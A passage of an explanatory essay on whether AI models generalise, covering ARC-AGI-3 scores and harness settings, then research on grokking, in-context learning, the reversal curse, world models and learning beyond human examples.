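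### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the example grids with simple turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what each action does, work out the goal and reach it over several levels. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation had solved all 135 games.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each completed level it is

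(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline gets 1 per cent for the level. Later levels count for more. Thinking is free, and only actions that change the game count, so the measure rewards learning from little experience. This makes it a rough version of the efficiency that Chollet put at the centre of his definition of intelligence.

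Humans are said to solve 100 per cent of the games because ARC Prize required at least two of each game's ten testers to have completed it. A typical person wouldn't necessarily get full marks. At launch, ARC Prize took the second-best tester as the baseline. Someone who finished every level but needed 44 per cent more actions than the baseline would score about 48 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the same score for the average tester on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but it based its estimate on the published records of people's games, whereas Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* puts human scores above 90 per cent without giving a calculation.

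When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.37 per cent. ARC Prize revised its paper in April and put the top score at 0.50 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6. Alberto lists the next records as 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent on another. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still reported the same scores at the end of October.

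### Why one model has two scores

A language model plays a game through a program called a harness, which sends it the current state of the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can still see. In July 2026 OpenAI complained that ARC Prize's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but when the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part.

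OpenAI reran Sol with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

Chollet accepted part of the complaint. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he allows general settings that are open to all of a company's customers but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. The Decoder also reports an earlier experiment with Duke University, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent with a harness that people had built by hand for a known game, and zero on an unfamiliar game. The distinction matters because the people who wrote the harness had evidently done much of the learning.

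ARC Prize now publishes two scores. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own tools for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations. Astra's results differ enormously between them:

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
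|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Turning reasoning off in the Provider Adapter lowers Astra's score by only a few points. On the Standard harness, Astra does better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model with reasoning turned off has no private reasoning for the harness to discard. That would fit OpenAI's diagnosis that the problem is mostly memory.

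TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent, which is still a big improvement for a successor model. Sol has no Provider Adapter score, and its 38.3 per cent can't stand in for one because OpenAI ran that test itself and used the public games. ARC Prize has also relayed a contestant's warning that results on public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results.

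ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with the Standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down. That is reasonable, and a common interface is clearly better for comparing companies. But the Standard harness tests note-taking as well as learning. People playing these games can remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and the Provider Adapter gives a model something similar without telling it anything about the games. The higher score is therefore more relevant for judging whether Astra can work out unfamiliar rules.

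Astra also learned the games from little play. With the Provider Adapter at its maximum reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. The median is an easier standard than the second-best tester. ARC Prize found that once a model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing far more actions than people, even in games they solved. Astra kept notes on objects, coordinates and the effects of each control in its own shorthand, and used them to plan several moves ahead.

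### Unfamiliar games or a familiar genre

OpenAI says Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3, meaning it has hardly any room left to improve on the benchmark. ARC Prize regards the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. It notes that the benchmark's games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most problems outside a test.

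It is also unclear how new the games were to the model. Developers could not have trained on the hidden games before the test appeared, but its format and 25 sample games have been public since March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the possibility that Anthropic prepared Opus 5 by collecting records of people solving similar puzzles, including their failed attempts, and then using reinforcement learning to reward exploration and the discovery of rules. Nobody outside the company knows whether it did, and ARC Prize credits the score to better reasoning. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out about five months after the test.

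On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with two other models. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder, Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on. He is right to be cautious, because one bad result on one kind of game could have many causes.

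OpenAI cites an example from outside the test, a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize designed this commercial card game, which came out after the end of Sol's training data. But people have written a great deal about the original Slay the Spire, so Sol may have needed only to combine known strategies in new ways. A single win is also little evidence of how often the model would succeed.

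If Astra trained on thousands of practice games with similar mechanics, its score still reflects generalisation to new cases of a familiar kind of task, because it had to work out the rules of each hidden game. Chollet's stronger standard requires fast learning of tasks that the developers could not have foreseen, and after March 2026 any developer could foresee that its models would face small grid games without instructions.

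A new test could help show whether Astra's 99.9 per cent came mostly from practice with ARC-like puzzles. Its format would have to stay secret until developers had finished training the models. The test would need several families of interactive problems that don't resemble ARC-AGI-3, each including both games that use common mechanics and games that combine rules in unusual ways. First-time human players would have to find both kinds equally hard. If Astra matched those players on both kinds, practice with ARC-like puzzles would be a poor explanation of its score. If it fell well behind them only on the unusual games, the score would mostly reflect familiarity with the genre. A developer could get a more direct answer by training two copies of a model, leaving all games of that genre out of one copy's training, and comparing the copies on the hidden games.

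## Whether networks learn rules or collections of special cases

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra was trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, which makes its score hard to interpret. In smaller experiments, researchers can avoid this problem by choosing all the training data themselves. They can also look inside a trained network and work out how it reaches its answers. They have found general rules in some networks and collections of special cases in others, sometimes for much the same task.

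### Why networks that could memorise everything often generalise

Networks that can memorise random labels still generalise well when trained on true ones, so something about their design or training must favour general patterns. Researchers call this an implicit bias because nobody added it deliberately.

*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes two likely sources of networks' bias toward simple, general solutions. One is the architecture. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a network with randomly chosen weights is exponentially more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. The other is the training process. On each pass through the data, a rule that covers a thousand examples is strengthened by all of them, in roughly the same direction, while the stored answer to one example is strengthened only by that example. The rule therefore tends to develop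 first.

Suppose one sum in a network's training data has the wrong answer. A large network will probably memorise the mistake. If it still adds neighbouring numbers correctly, researchers call this benign overfitting, because the mistake has little effect on other answers. The essay suggests that some odd failures of language models may be similar. A model may give the memorised answer to a famous brainteaser even when the logic has been changed, yet reason well about problems that don't resemble a famous brainteaser.

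But a preference for simplicity doesn't guarantee that a network learns the right rule. The essay cites work by Harshay Shah and colleagues in which simpler functions generalised worse, and adds that what counts as simple can depend on the architecture and the training objective.

### Addition on a clock face

In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit, called the modulus. Clocks work in a similar way, so seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock. Modular addition has become a standard test of what networks learn because the full table of sums is small and researchers can withhold any part of it from training.

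In *Grokking* (2022), Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's chat models, on parts of such tables. One network got nearly every training example right within 1,000 steps but did badly on the hidden examples, and it took close to a million steps to do equally well on them. The researchers called this late, sudden generalisation grokking.

Neel Nanda and colleagues then worked out what one of these networks was doing, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They used a modulus of 113, which gives 12,769 possible pairs, and trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of them. Its method has three steps:

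1. Turn each number n into an angle, 2πkn/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the cosine and sine of the angle.
2. Combine the angles α and β of the two numbers, using the school identities cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.
3. Give every possible answer, with its own angle γ, the score cos(α + β − γ). This is highest when the answer is right.

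On a twelve-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so seven and eight become 210 and 240 degrees. The identities give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, which is 90 degrees, or three o'clock. With 113 numbers round the dial and a frequency of 1, the right answer would score 1 and the one next to it 0.998, so a small error could reverse their order. The network adds the scores from five frequencies, which widens the gap. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2.

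Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the calculation. The network's performance collapsed when they removed the five frequencies and improved when they removed the others. They also found that a gradual process lay behind the sudden jump in accuracy. The network first memorised its examples, then slowly built the trigonometric method while its test accuracy was still poor. Weight decay, a part of training that constantly shrinks the weights, then removed the memorised answers.

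This network learned a real rule from examples, without anyone telling it about angles, and the rule covers the roughly 8,900 pairs left out of its training. But the network can't add with a modulus of 114 and has no symbol for the number 113. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that small changes to a network's design can lead it to learn a different algorithm for the same sums.

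### How larger models add

Language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else, and their methods seem messier. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied several models, including Llama 3 8B, and found that a small share of neurons accounted for most of their arithmetic performance. Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range or a number with a certain last digit, and makes the matching answers more likely. No single neuron computes the sum, but together they usually make the right answer the most likely one. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", or collection of rules of thumb.

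Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its method, circuit tracing, replaces parts of the network with a more readable substitute made of features, components that tend to match recognisable ideas. Researchers trace how the features affect each other, then check the result by changing the corresponding activity in the original model. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum at about 92, another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and the two results combined to give 95.

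When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had presumably learned this explanation from text, separately from the method it used. A model's clear account of how to do a task is therefore poor evidence that it does the task that way.

A rough estimate and a last digit can together form a complete method of addition. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so an estimate that narrows the answer to a range of ten always leads to the right result. Longer numbers require a proportionally more precise estimate. For Turing's sum, the range would have to be about a ten-thousandth of the answer, whereas carrying works the same way however many digits there are. If a model adds by estimating, it should make more mistakes on long numbers when it has to answer immediately.

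Individual parts of this method can also be general. Anthropic found that the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in text without any plus sign, such as when the model was predicting the year of a journal volume. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that several models, including Llama 3.1 8B, represent numbers partly as positions on circles and add them much as Nanda's network does. The two descriptions may be compatible, because a neuron that responds to one last digit could be a small part of a circle with ten positions.

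These methods still explain only part of what large models do. Anthropic's researchers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, so they may not show how the model usually works.

### When a network stops relying on its training tasks

A network trained on modular addition has one task, but a chat model must work out from each prompt which task the user wants. It can often do so from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. The model might be recognising a task from its training or learning a new one.

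*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these possibilities. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. The prompt contains up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and a result, the weighted sum of those numbers plus random noise. The network must predict the next result. The researchers trained networks on different numbers of hidden lists, then tested them on new lists.

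A network that has memorised its training tasks should assume that the hidden list is one of those it has seen. The best it can do is to average the stored lists, giving list i a weight proportional to

e^(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the list's total squared error on the examples in the prompt and σ² is the variance of the noise. A network that has learned the general method should allow for any list, and estimate it by ridge regression:

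ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X holds the inputs from the prompt, y holds the results, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose a version has a single weight and a noise variance of 0.25, the value the researchers used. The training tasks had weights of 1 and 4, and the prompt contains four examples in which an input of 1 gives a result of 2. The memorising method estimates the weight at 1.00, because 1 is the training weight closer to 2. Ridge regression gives 1.88, and more examples like these would bring it closer to 2.

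Raventós and colleagues' networks behaved like the memorising method when trained on up to about 64 tasks, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, the networks moved towards ridge regression, and the main network had a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training examples of the same tasks made the network rely more on its stored lists below that threshold, but brought it closer to ridge regression above it, even though the memorising method would have given a lower training loss.

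The threshold depends on the network. It was around 2,900 tasks for a smaller one, and it rose with more or wider layers and fell with stronger weight decay. Bigger networks therefore seem to need more distinct training tasks before they generalise beyond them. The tasks also have to differ enough from one another. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) restricted the range of directions the hidden lists could take in training. Even with 2,048 training tasks, networks handled directions far outside that range only once it reached about 120 degrees.

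General behaviour may not last, either. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found that networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks first behaved like the general method and later like the memorising one. They argue that memorising eventually fits the training data better but is more complex, so networks take longer to adopt it. The delay grows faster than the number of tasks. Their formula for this trade-off, with only three adjustable quantities, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training.

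If networks always return to memorising eventually, the apparent threshold could partly reflect when the researchers stopped training. But Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller networks four times longer and saw much the same behaviour. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also hypothesises a critical level of diversity above which a network never goes on to memorise. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), a mathematical treatment, shows a similar split on a small scale. Error on new tasks rose during training with a task diversity of 10 but fell steadily with 100.

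### New maps and longer routes

Many useful tasks need a chain of steps, each depending on the last. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied one such task in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, finding the shortest route across a grid with some connections blocked. They trained an eight-layer transformer on random walks over several maps, then fine-tuned it on shortest routes from only one of those maps. The model had to write each route as a list of compass directions, without writing out any intermediate reasoning.

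On the other maps, the network found a shortest route more than 90 per cent of the time, provided the route was no longer than those in training. It can't have copied these routes from its fine-tuning examples, because the maps share no locations. But it had already learned the layouts from the random walks, so it was combining a new skill with familiar layouts.

Longer routes were much harder, even on the map used for training. The researchers split each long route in two and tested the halves separately to check whether longer routes were harder because they contain more chances to go wrong.

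| | 21–30 moves | 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both halves correct when tested separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct, given that both halves were | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The network could usually find both halves of a route but often failed to join them. Generating ten attempts and choosing the shortest raised its scores but did not remove the decline. Adding about 1 per cent more training examples, with routes of 32 or 34 moves, raised success on 30-move routes to nearly 90 per cent. Tong and colleagues call this a rescue, but 30-move routes were then no longer beyond the training range. The result shows that developers can extend that range with a small proportion of extra examples, but the network still needed them to do it.

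Rocha, Dutra and colleagues argue in *Exactness at Inference* (2026) that failures beyond the training data are unavoidable for any model that only approximates the process behind its data. Common types of network approximate curves with straight pieces. One trained on y = x² between −1 and 4 can fit that range closely, but beyond it the last straight piece continues. Even if that piece matched the curve's value and slope at x = 4, it would reach 64 at x = 10, where the true value is 100, and more examples between −1 and 4 would not correct the error.

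The argument works well for curves but is too strict as a general test. Nanda's network only approximates its cosines, yet it gets the sums right because the right answer only needs to have the highest score. The shortest-route network isn't exact either, but it is still very useful on a new map. Small errors matter more when a model has to build on its own output many times.

Writing out the steps can help because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can calculate before each token. Once it writes down an intermediate result, it can read it and continue from there. Cem Anil and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, found that ordinary fine-tuning generalised poorly to longer problems whatever the size of the model. Showing a pretrained model worked examples in the prompt, with the steps written out, dramatically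 improved its performance. Reasoning similarly reduced GPT-5's illegal chess moves. Tong and colleagues' network could not write out intermediate steps, so a reasoning model that can plan a route in stages may not fail in the same way.

### Facts that work in one direction

If Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, then Tom Cruise is her son. *The Reversal Curse* (2023), by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, showed that language models often fail to make this kind of inference. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as "this person is the composer of that work". When given the description and asked for the name, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. The same problem appeared when GPT-4 was asked about real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity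 only 33 per cent of the time.

This can happen because the loss on a sentence that puts A before B trains the model to predict B from A, but doesn't directly train it to predict A from B. A person who learns the sentence usually learns a relationship between A and B, which they can use in either direction.

Berglund and colleagues noted, however, that a model can reverse a fact when the fact is in its prompt, so the models have learned the general rule about mothers and sons. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2025) found that models usually generalised more flexibly, including to reversals, when they learned from the prompt than when they were fine-tuned. Fine-tuning worked better when the researchers first had a model write out what followed from the facts and added the results to the training data. Other researchers have largely removed the reversal curse in small experiments by also training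 on reversed text. The models therefore seem to lack a way to apply a rule they have learned to a stored fact that isn't in the prompt. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* mentions a related proposal, that some kinds of generalisation require a system to recall specific past experiences and not just the patterns it extracted from them.

Language models can sometimes use facts flexibly after learning them by rote. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) invented 100 pairs of names or titles for each of five relationships, including mothers and authors. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to repeat the pairs with a meaningless token between them, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". Then they fine-tuned it briefly on half the pairs, with a real question such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

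On average, the model then answered 76 per cent of differently worded questions correctly, compared with 36 per cent before the second stage. It could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. More thorough memorising improved accuracy. For the author facts, accuracy on new wordings rose from 35 per cent after three passes through the pairs to 98 per cent after twenty. Even one question about one author, repeated for eight passes, was enough to reach about 75 per cent accuracy.

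The model already had a concept of a mother and could handle questions about one in several languages, so it only had to learn what the token stood for. It could then use all its memorised pairs to answer questions in new wordings. These questions still gave the first name and asked for the second, so they don't test whether the model had overcome the reversal curse. But they do show that a model can generalise from memorised material when it has a rule to apply.

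### A board inside the network, and a missing law of gravity

Chen and colleagues defined a world model as the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Researchers have looked for world models by training networks on the moves of a board game without showing them the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on about 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip each other's pieces. Each game was written as a list of squares, and the transformer almost always predicted legal moves. In one test, the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all games, and the network still made almost no illegal moves in those games. A separate small network,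 called a probe, could read the state of nearly every square from the transformer's internal activity. When the researchers changed that activity to represent a different board, the transformer's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the new board, which showed that it was using its internal board to choose moves.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a stricter test, based on the idea that a world model should help with new tasks. They took networks trained on Othello or planetary orbits, fine-tuned them on small sets of new examples, and examined how the networks generalised.

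Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For each of five samples of solar systems, they used software to find the formula that best described the transformer's predictions. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when applied to the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

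Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying what the values represented, and asked them to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models had surely read Newton's law many times, so they failed to recognise when to use it. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now old.

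In Othello, Vafa and colleagues' networks still predicted legal moves, but when they learned a new task they tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same moves. Even when a network reconstructed the board wrongly, the legal moves on its version often matched those on the real one. This makes sense for a network trained only to predict moves, because details that don't affect the moves don't improve its predictions. It also fits other work they cite that found a bag of heuristics inside an Othello network.

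In the tests by Vafa's team, though, the Othello-trained transformer could, after fine-tuning, say which colour had more discs 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the same network without Othello training. It had therefore learned something about the board that was useful for other purposes, even if this was an incomplete representation of the board. Li's team had tested whether the network used a board to choose moves, while Vafa's team tested whether it would use one for other tasks, so both results can be right.

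In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why orbit networks miss Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so their network started with no information about which bins were neighbours and learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary decimal coordinates in a simplified version of the task and added noise during training so that the network would learn to cope with its own errors. Their network made better predictions but still did not use Newton's law. Given 100 past positions, it worked out the planet's ellipse and continued along it, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

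The researchers then allowed the network to see only two positions. Two points don't fix an ellipse, but for small time steps they are enough to apply Newton's law:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The acceleration comes from the force, and a simple probe could now read the force from the network's activity with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for the network that saw 100 positions. But the Newtonian network was worse at predicting orbits far ahead, because the ellipse, though a less general theory, is less sensitive to noise. This is a problem for Sutskever's argument that predicting well means understanding the underlying reality, at least when a less general pattern predicts better on the training data. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

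Training data can have a similar effect. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025) trained GPT-2 models to move around grids. The model trained on random walks built an internal system of coordinates, while the ones trained to find shortest routes relied on the list of moves so far. Adding random walks to the shortest-route models' training later improved their generalisation, but they still relied on the list of moves.

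### From small networks to chat models

In these experiments, rules were more likely when the training tasks were numerous and varied, when a solution needed only a short chain of steps, and when the model had room to write the steps out. Chat models meet the first condition overall, since their training text must contain far more than 32,768 kinds of task. But that text covers some subjects thousands of times more often than others, and larger networks seem to need more variety. The same model could easily learn a rule for adding short numbers but only special cases for an obscure area of tax. Reasoning models have much more room to write out their steps than the chat models of 2023 did.

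Small experiments are best at showing what is possible. Nanda's network learned a rule from examples, and Vafa's predicted almost perfectly without learning the true rule, but we can't infer from these results how often either happens in a model thousands of times larger. Grokking is especially hard to extrapolate to large models because Nanda's network trained on the same few thousand sums thousands of times, while developers usually pass over most of their pretraining text only once or a few times.

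Some findings have also held in larger models. Tong and colleagues found that with a fixed number of training examples, their route-finding model learned more from many different questions than from many solutions to fewer questions. At one low budget, it scored 94 per cent with one solution per question and 82 per cent with up to 32. They repeated the comparison on mathematics problems with Qwen 2.5 7B, a chat model, using about 1,000 examples for each of two kinds of problem. The differences on physics problems were modest but in the same direction. The model scored 77 per cent after training on questions that covered as many different operations as possible, 70 per cent after training on ten solutions per question, and 68 per cent without the extra training.

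To find out what the largest models do, researchers would need one whose training data they could search. They could choose a skill, such as adding long numbers or working out tax, remove certain kinds of case from the data before training, and trace how the model handles the rest. Before testing it on the missing cases, they would list the mistakes they would expect if it had learned a rule with limited range, and those they would expect if it had learned a collection of heuristics. If the model's mistakes matched one list much better than the other, and changing the parts of the model they had traced changed those mistakes as expected, they would have good evidence of how it worked. Repeating this with models of several sizes would show whether larger ones rely more on rules or just have room for more special cases.

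## Whether training can take a model past its examples

A network that learns a rule from examples can apply it to new cases, but the people who wrote the examples could already do the task. A harder test is whether a model can outperform them or solve problems that none of them could. Imitation alone achieves some of this. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards might achieve more, but researchers disagree about whether it adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

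### Outvoting the teachers

Suppose three judges decide cases independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time. All three are right in 21.6 per cent of cases and exactly two in 43.2 per cent, so a majority verdict is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With eleven such judges, the figure is 75.3 per cent. The majority does better than a single judge only because the judges make different mistakes. If they all went wrong in the same cases, the majority would be right only 60 per cent of the time.

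A language model can take a vote like this even though nobody designed it to. If it trains on the verdicts of all three judges, it learns how common each verdict is in each case. When two judges convict and one acquits, it gives conviction a probability of two-thirds. A model that chose at random according to these probabilities would be right 60 per cent of the time, the same as each judge. A model that always gave the most probable verdict would follow the majority and be right 64.8 per cent of the time.

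Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At temperature τ, a model chooses each answer with a probability proportional to p^(1/τ), where p is the probability it learned. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. Lowering it to 0.1 turns odds of 2 to 1 into odds of 1,024 to 1, so the model nearly always gives the majority answer.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested the idea on chess. They trained three small transformers on games from the website Lichess, capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models saw the moves and results as text, without the board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. For the model capped at 1000, this was about 500 points above the cap, an advantage that should let a player score about 95 per cent against a weaker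 opponent under the usual rating formula.

The model capped at 1500 did not outperform its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games lacked variety. Weak players often find good moves but blunder in different ways, so a vote removes the blunders. Stronger players may all miss the same difficult idea, and a vote cannot recover a move that hardly anyone plays. As support, the researchers found that moves in common positions varied less in the data with the higher cap. They state that their result is about removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond every human expert.

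Voting can also pool knowledge. If three writers each know one of three subjects perfectly and guess among four possible answers in the other two, each is right half the time overall. In their combined text, the right answer in every subject appears 50 per cent of the time and each wrong answer about 17 per cent of the time, so a model trained on that text will always be right if it gives the most probable answer. This effect probably explains some of the breadth of chat models. It fails wherever a misconception is more common in the text than the truth.

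### More combinations than any text contains

Averaging can't produce something that no teacher attempted. Arora and Goyal (2023) argue in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* that imitation can still give a model abilities that its training text never demonstrated, because there are too many combinations of skills for any text to show them all.

If there were ten thousand basic skills, they would form about 4 × 10¹⁴ groups of four. Olmo 3's pretraining text could be divided into about 6 × 10¹⁰ passages of 100 tokens. If every passage used ten skills, it would contain 210 groups of four, and even if no group were repeated, the whole text would cover only about 3 per cent of the groups. A model that could handle 10 per cent of them must have learned to handle most of those without an example.

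Arora and Goyal's account of how this happens starts from the avoidable part of the next-token loss, which is what remains after subtracting the uncertainty in the text itself. They use a well-known example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. If a model can't choose between the two groups, its avoidable loss on a question about who feared violence is ln 2, or about 0.69. Measurements on earlier models suggest that increasing parameters and data tenfold roughly halves the avoidable loss, so misunderstandings like this should become rarer at a similar rate.

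If the skills each passage requires are chosen at random, the passages that require any particular combination are a fair sample of all passages. A model that misunderstands few passages overall must then do well on most combinations, including combinations absent from its training data. Arora and Goyal prove that, under their assumptions, competence at combinations improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

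The theory depends heavily on the assumption that skills are mixed at random. People often combine tax with arithmetic but seldom with rhyme, so a model could be bad at limericks about inheritance tax without much effect on its loss. The theory also takes the measured improvement with scale as given and does not explain why networks learn this way. It is a good argument against the view that a model must have seen each combination of skills before, but it gives no reason to expect a skill that appears nowhere in the training text.

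### When the examples give too much away

On some tasks, imitation fails even with plenty of correct examples. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan describe one that resembles a simple railway map. Several lines run out from a central station and never meet again. The prompt lists every link between neighbouring stations in random order and names one terminus, and the model must write out the route from the centre. Only the first step requires a choice, and anyone can choose correctly by working back from the terminus.

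Next-token training makes this hard to learn. When the model learns to predict the third station, it is already given the correct second station, so it only has to look up which one comes next. The researchers call this a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Once the model has learned to look up the later stations, only the first step can still teach it to work backwards, and it can get that step right reliably only if the whole backward search is correct. If the search had five steps and four possible procedures for each, there would be 1,024 combinations, and training would not reward the nearly correct ones.

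Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two kinds of network on 200,000 of these maps. The models learned the training examples perfectly, but on new maps of the same shape they did no better than choosing a line at random, which is right about 20 per cent of the time with five lines. When the researchers had the models write the route backwards, even networks trained from scratch could learn the task. Hiding the earlier stations during training, so that the model had to predict the whole route at once, also worked on some of the easier maps. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (2025) reports that modern next-token models still struggle with the task.

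Here the model goes wrong at the first step, and its later steps follow perfectly from that choice. This differs from LeCun's complaint that small errors build up over a long answer.

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, found a milder version of the problem in open-ended tasks. In one task, every training example names two children and then the parent they share, and the model must produce new valid examples. The researchers compare this to writing the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", where the writer needs the punchline before choosing the opening. With 10 parents and 100 children each, a model would have to learn only 1,000 links if it planned the parent first, but about 100,000 pairs if it learned which child can follow which.

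Nagarajan and colleagues scored each model by the share of its outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. On two of the four tasks, Gemma 2B, a small Google model, scored nearly five times as high when trained to predict several tokens at once as when trained to predict only the next one. Most of the next-token model's failures were copies of training examples. But smaller transformers gained little or nothing, and in a trial on news summaries, variety increased only slightly for the larger models. The researchers also expect the gap to shrink with more training data. The results are therefore evidence that next-token training uses data inefficiently on such tasks, but they don't show that it can't learn them.

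Low temperature is also a problem for originality. It helped the chess models by removing unusual moves, but a model that always gives its most probable answer will give the same one every time. Nagarajan and colleagues avoided this in their tasks by putting random characters before each training example, then supplying new random characters when they wanted a new output. The models produced varied and valid answers even when they always chose the most probable token. The researchers say they don't fully understand why.

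The models in both studies had to answer without writing out their working. A reasoning model could trace the railway line backwards before answering, which would turn the hard version of the task into the easy one. The experiments therefore show what can go wrong when a model imitates answers given without working, as they are in much of the text on the web.

### One success in 256 attempts

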